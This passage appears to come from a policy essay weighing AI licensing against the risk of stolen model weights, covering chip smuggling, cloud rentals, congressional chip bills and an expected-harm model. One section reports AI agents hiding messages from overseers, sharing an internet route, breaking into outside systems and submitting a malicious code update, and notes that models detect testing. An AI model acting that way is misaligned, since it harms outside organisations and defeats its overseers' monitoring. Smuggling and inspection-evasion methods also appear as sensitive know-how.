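To go further, the provider has to inspect its customers' files. The developer could supply a digital fingerprint of the stolen file to check them against, but a thief can defeat the usual kind of fingerprint by changing a single number in the file or encrypting it before uploading it. Comparing the weights themselves, as an expert might for a court, would require either giving every provider the original weights or sending customers' models to the developer.

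Some newer chips also encrypt data while they work on it, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection, and banning it would make all cloud customers less secure, including AI developers that keep their weights on rented machines.

Companies that run models for customers, such as Fireworks AI, are in a better position to spot a stolen model because they load the weights themselves and can see the size and arrangement of each part. If a developer warned them that someone had stolen a model with a particular architecture, they could check for it without reading any customer's conversations. A careful thief, however, would avoid these companies and rent bare machines.

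A know-your-customer rule is therefore mostly a check on who the customer is. Customers can easily hide their identity behind a shell company, and this is hardest to detect in small orders, where the amount isn't suspicious. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, observes that most of the alleged chip smuggling involved a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seemed to need. A thief who wanted two servers would not raise that suspicion.

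### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The controls on chip exports to China show how well such rules work against well-funded buyers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many chips each sells. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Nobody knows that share, but Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and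 corporate fraud.

Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap provides less support than independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

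Trade records offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

The highest recent estimate is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* puts this at up to 1.5 million chips, but the article's own arithmetic gives that figure only if all the chips were a newer type that uses more power. If they were all H200s, there would be about 2.1 million.

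The exact number of smuggled chips hardly matters to a weight thief, who needs only enough to run one copy of the model. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the smuggled chips could run around 41,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Chinese dealers can sell export-controlled chips openly because doing so is legal in China. CNAS (2025) reports finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Another route is through universities. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced their purchases in Chinese government records.

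Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Allen described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. According to Tom's Hardware, American prosecutors in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of using substitute servers and moving identification labels to hide the diversion of $510 million worth of equipment to China. They allege that this equipment was part of about $2.5 billion worth sold to a company in Southeast Asia.

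The case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, is less clear. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that about 50,000 were missing when Nvidia audited it in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia had trouble counting 136,000 chips with the buyer's cooperation, a government agency is unlikely to keep track of every pair of servers.

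Renting has been even harder to measure. Asia Times recounts a WSJ story about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. At eight chips per server, they rented 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold in the November rule, but this appeared to break no law at the time.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide mostly because providers don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a know-your-customer system because without one the government can't tell how far Chinese firms are getting around existing rules. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

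Banning rentals could make thieves harder to catch. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose, because it lets the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing and cut off their access later. A provider can close an account in minutes, but the US has no such control over a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings which indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, neither BIS nor any American cloud company could see what Moonshot ran on those servers.

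### The chip bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed, though none of the three bills was yet law. The bills gained momentum from a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

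- The *AI Overwatch Act* would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent.
- The *Chip Security Act* would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking or auditing advanced chips sent abroad.
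- The *Match Act* would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

All three concern either chips that leave the United States or the machines that make chips. They would not affect a thief in Ohio who bought two servers from an American dealer.

The Chip Security Act would help most with smuggling. One way to track a chip is to have it answer signals from computers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Tracking shows where a chip is, but not what it is running.

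*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who admits to having no legal experience, identifies a real weakness in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Commerce could choose "periodic" on-site audits as the security mechanism, and the text doesn't require them to be unannounced. Advance notice would help smugglers who relabel servers before inspections. Commerce would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

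Nvidia has voluntarily taken a step toward tracking its chips. Eastland reports that on November 30 it said it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to install software that can track the chips' locations, so that the American government can audit them. Nvidia and other chip companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

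Congress may also have to settle whether BIS had the authority to issue its November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to treat such rentals as outside export law, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. HeadTopics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips* reports that the House has passed a bill of this kind by Representative Michael Lawler. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and a data center operator facing punishment for one of those deals would have good reason to challenge them.

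### The cost to lawful users

A know-your-customer rule with a threshold of 750 chips affects few customers, but every operator has to do some checking to find them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, since BIS counts linked data centers together. Small providers will find it cheaper to turn away customers whose ownership is hard to trace, including some legitimate ones.

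Lowering the threshold far enough to catch one stolen copy would be much more expensive. A 16-chip threshold would cover hospitals, university departments and start-ups. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch AI data showing that companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, enough for well over a million 16-chip setups like the thief's. Officials would have to find a handful of stolen models among them, using customer records that contain little information about what anyone runs.

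Licenses on the chips themselves would worry foreign buyers more. A hospital in Brazil would have to trust that an American agency, or a manufacturer under its orders, would keep renewing its chips' licenses during a trade dispute. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

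The satellite example is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures don't show that American controls caused the growth. Asia Times reports that Beijing wants Chinese data centers to favor domestic chips, and China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. More important for stolen weights, any chip with enough memory can run a copied model once someone has adapted the software. If buyers abroad moved to Huawei to avoid American permissions, the United States would lose the sales and the records of who bought the chips.

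## What licensing achieves if a stolen copy is already in use

Suppose a thief has stolen a frontier model from its developer, has not been caught, and is running it on two servers with its refusals removed. The developer and its competitors must still meet every condition of their licenses. According to premises (3) and (4) of the objection, those conditions now achieve nothing, because the thief can use the same model without meeting them and only honest firms bear the burden.

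### The case that the rules no longer matter

A single group can cause some harms. If a group that wants to release a contagious virus has a model that can help make one, it hardly matters how well ten companies screen their customers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor broadened their 2023 objection to licensing. They class licenses as *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. They say such policies are brittle because a leak of weights defeats them, and that until then they draw attention away from protecting what an attacker would target.

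Licensing may also put lawful firms at a disadvantage, because a license condition that delays a release makes security teams wait for a model the thief can already use. A 2026 article on Lawfare warns that licensing could damage American AI companies in competition with China. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a similar criticism of nonproliferation in general, and favors making the systems people already use harder to attack.

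In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also object that limits on releases unfairly burden the companies that build tools instead of the people who misuse them. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on selling a useful model. It doesn't apply to a rule that a company must guard its weights or control its own AI agents, because in those cases the company's own conduct creates the danger.

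### Spending on defenses instead

The third part of the case is that governments should prepare for misuse by anyone, however they got the model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes keeping track of the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to train, from keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from people who would misuse it. The second aim gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing an ability falls so fast. She writes that something that needed a world-class data center often runs on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the delay was a year or less.

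Toner compares this to a world in which bomb makers need less uranium each year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would therefore treat the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available as an *adaptation buffer*. During it, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, build up disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies rework their security. These measures would work equally well whether an attacker had stolen, downloaded or trained the model.

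Narayanan and Kapoor call their version *resilience* and list the theft of a closed model's weights among the shocks it should absorb. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press;
- building the government's technical expertise and funding research on AI risks;
- early warning systems, reporting of incidents, and help for defenders who adopt AI;
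- encouraging competition and open-weight models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Their 2026 essay also proposes using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and small businesses, and rewarding people who report flaws in software made outside the technology industry. They point out that when worms spread across the early internet, the remedy was better software and faster fixes, not restrictions on who could own a computer.

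The case for these defenses is good, but it is a weaker argument against licensing than it first appears. Toner favors limited measures that delay the spread of an ability, and she says her view is not so different from that of people who want to stop China from stealing American models. She also says her argument does not apply to tracking the frontier or to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

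Developers would pay for most license conditions, while taxpayers would pay for most of the defenses, so excusing a developer from guarding its weights would not give a hospital any more money for its defenses. Licensing and defense do compete for legislators' attention. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions on companies tempt governments because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

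Defenses may also come too late. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, at roughly $1,000 each. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders, but in the Firefox case defenders had found the flaws first and users were still exposed.

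Licensing could even improve the defenses. Toner's buffer starts when somebody can forecast clearly what an ability will let attackers do, and a developer whose license requires it to test its models produces that forecast. If the developer then reports a theft, officials know roughly what the thief can do. The forecast would have gaps, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

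### One holder or many

Under premise (4), the danger is either contained or loose. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat the spread of an ability as a matter of degree. They want societies to reduce the harm expected from any given amount of spread, as a complement to limiting the spread.

The number of holders matters even for harms that need only one culprit. Suppose each holder of a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of using it for a mass killing. The yearly risk is 0.1 percent with one holder, but with 1,000 independent holders the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. A thief is probably more dangerous than the average holder, but even if this thief's own chance were 5 percent, the other 1,000 would still account for most of the danger. The effect is simpler for fraud and ransomware, since a hundred gangs with the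 model will rob more people than one will.

After one theft, it is still worth keeping anyone else from getting the model. A license can do that by requiring the robbed developer and its competitors to protect their weights from a second thief, and by stopping developers from publishing models that are too dangerous. The first thief may also keep the copy private, because an intelligence service that shares it loses its advantage.

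If the thief posts the file publicly instead, many more people will have the model, and no license can reverse that. The objection is then right, or nearly right, about that model, but it doesn't apply to the developer's next model, which the thief doesn't have.

### How long a stolen copy keeps its edge

After a theft, the developer keeps improving its models while the stolen copy stays the same. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which models had to take control of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in late June. Someone who stole it then would have had, five months later, a model that failed a test its successors passed.

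The network was small, no human defended it, and an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers can do. A thief, however, would run a stolen copy without safeguards too.

AISI called the pace of progress since April "striking", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Fast progress makes a stolen copy outdated sooner but makes the next theft more serious.

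The copy also loses its advantage over models that anyone can download. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with the record of closed models, using an index that combines many tests. On average, it had to go back four months to find a closed model that was not clearly better, and six months to find one that the open model outscored.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks somewhat wider for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on separate tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated the gap at 5.7 months, according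 to The Decoder, and in October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven.

On these figures, someone who steals a model on the day of its release has something the public lacks for roughly four to seven months. If the theft happens three months before release, that period is roughly seven to ten months.

These are averages, and a thief would choose the best model available. Several things could make the advantage last longer:

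- *Tests flatter open models.* *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI agrees that its own figure may be too low, partly because open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder for public tests.
- *Some advances are unusually large.* AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In July it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with CAISI (2026), its American counterpart. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.
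- *Publishers hold things back.* The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes how Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. On the company's own unverified test, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a version without these precautions. A thief gets whatever the developer trained the closed model to do.

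If a license kept dangerous abilities out of open-weight models, fewer people would have those abilities, but whoever stole the weights would have them to themselves for longer.

A stolen model keeps its abilities after newer models surpass it. If it could help someone make a virus on the day of the theft, it can still do so three years later. By then other sources may offer the same help, which would make the theft matter less, but the danger would remain. Newer models protect people only if hospitals and software companies use them for defense.

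The thief can also get more out of an old copy without new training by paying for it to use more tokens. According to The Decoder, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from two million to ten million lengthened the hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. Training a model not to refuse requests costs even less. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

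Making the model more capable in general is much harder. Gomes points out that being able to run someone else's model is different from being able to train or adapt one, and the computing power for advanced training is still concentrated in a few places. This would hold back a criminal gang, but probably not a foreign AI company with thousands of chips and its own researchers. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Such a company would start that work from the stolen copy to build its next model, so the four-to-seven-month estimate doesn't apply to it.

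A licensing agency should not keep conditions on a model forever, because models age. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the developer's version from lawful customers protects very few people. The agency would do better to apply its strict terms to newer models.

### Harm from the firms themselves

The objection assumes that a model in the hands of an identifiable firm is fairly safe, but in 2026 several firms' own models attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that OpenAI's agents misbehaved on the company's systems for two months before they broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and shared a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server, and repaired it without discovering the messages.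 Hugging Face detected and stopped the later attack, but OpenAI took several more days to realize its models were responsible.

The following week Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which Claude models had attacked other organizations' systems. Meta reported a similar attack soon afterward.

The incident involved no theft, so catching thieves would not have prevented it. But a licensing agency could have required the companies to isolate the machines on which agents train, review the logs, and report early signs of trouble. Inspectors might well have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, as the company itself did. Still, a duty to monitor communication between agents would have had a fair chance of ending the incident in less than two months.

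A license required only for release would not have covered OpenAI's agents, because they did their damage during training and testing. Lawfare makes the same criticism of rules that focus on deployment, since some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally.

Testing has risks of its own. When AISI was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model submitted a malicious update to a real software project, whose owner spotted and rejected it. In many of the year's incidents, testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking to find out what it could do. A license that required more of this testing would also need to require better isolation.

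### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when license conditions are still worthwhile. Suppose that one thief and ten licensed firms have frontier models, and that a serious incident causes $30 billion in harm. Each year, the thief has a 5 percent chance of causing an incident. Each firm has a 1 percent chance without license conditions and a 0.5 percent chance with them. The conditions cost each firm $100 million a year, including the cost of delays.

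Without conditions, the expected harm is $1.5 billion a year from the thief and $3 billion from the firms, or $4.5 billion in total. With conditions, the harm from the thief stays at $1.5 billion and the harm from the firms falls to $1.5 billion. Adding the $1 billion cost of the conditions brings the total to $4 billion, so the conditions save $500 million a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

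| Assumption changed | Without conditions ($ billion a year) | With conditions, including their cost | Effect of the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 4.0 | Saves 0.5 |
| The thief is ten times as dangerous (50 percent) | 18.0 | 17.5 | Saves 0.5 |
| Each firm is ten times safer (0.1 percent, or 0.05 with conditions) | 1.8 | 2.65 | Costs 0.85 |
| Conditions slow down defenders, so the thief's chance rises to 8 percent | 4.5 | 4.9 | Costs 0.4 |
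| Conditions also cut each firm's yearly chance of a new theft from 5 percent to 1 percent | 5.25 | 4.15 | Saves 1.1 |

The thief in the second row does far more damage, yet the conditions save exactly as much as before. The thief's harm is the same with and without the conditions, so it cancels out. In symbols, the conditions are worth having when

N × (q − r) × H > C + (t′ − t) × H

where N is the number of firms, q and r are each firm's chance of an incident without and with conditions, H is the harm per incident, C is the total cost, and t and t′ are the thief's chance without and with conditions. If the conditions don't affect the thief, t′ equals t and the last term disappears. Premise (4) then tells us that the thief is dangerous but gives no reason to stop regulating the firms.

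The objection holds in the third and fourth rows. In the third, the firms were already so safe that the conditions cost more than the harm they prevent. In the fourth, the conditions help the thief by weakening everyone else, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear. With the original figures, a rise in the thief's chance from 5 percent to about 6.7 percent is enough to erase the savings. A condition that keeps a model from security teams for months might raise it that much, but a requirement to isolate training machines probably wouldn't.

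The calculation assumes that harms add up, so that two disasters are twice as bad as one. But some disasters might be so complete that a second would make no difference, and then only the chance of at least one matters. If the thief has a 5 percent chance of causing such a disaster in a year, the conditions reduce the total yearly chance from about 14.1 percent to 9.6 percent. If the thief's chance is 90 percent, they reduce the total only from 91.0 percent to 90.5 percent. The objection is close to correct in that case, because rules on other people can barely reduce the risk when a thief is almost certain to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

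Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation because they argue that probabilities of AI disasters have no sound basis. There is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude, and it may be unclear even whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. The figures here are invented, so the half billion dollars is not evidence for licensing.

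The formula still helps show which guesses matter. People know least about the thief's chance of causing a disaster, but this matters only if the disaster would be irreversible or the conditions would change that chance. The firms' own record matters in every case, and because the firms are known, officials can learn about it from logs, incident reports and victims' complaints.
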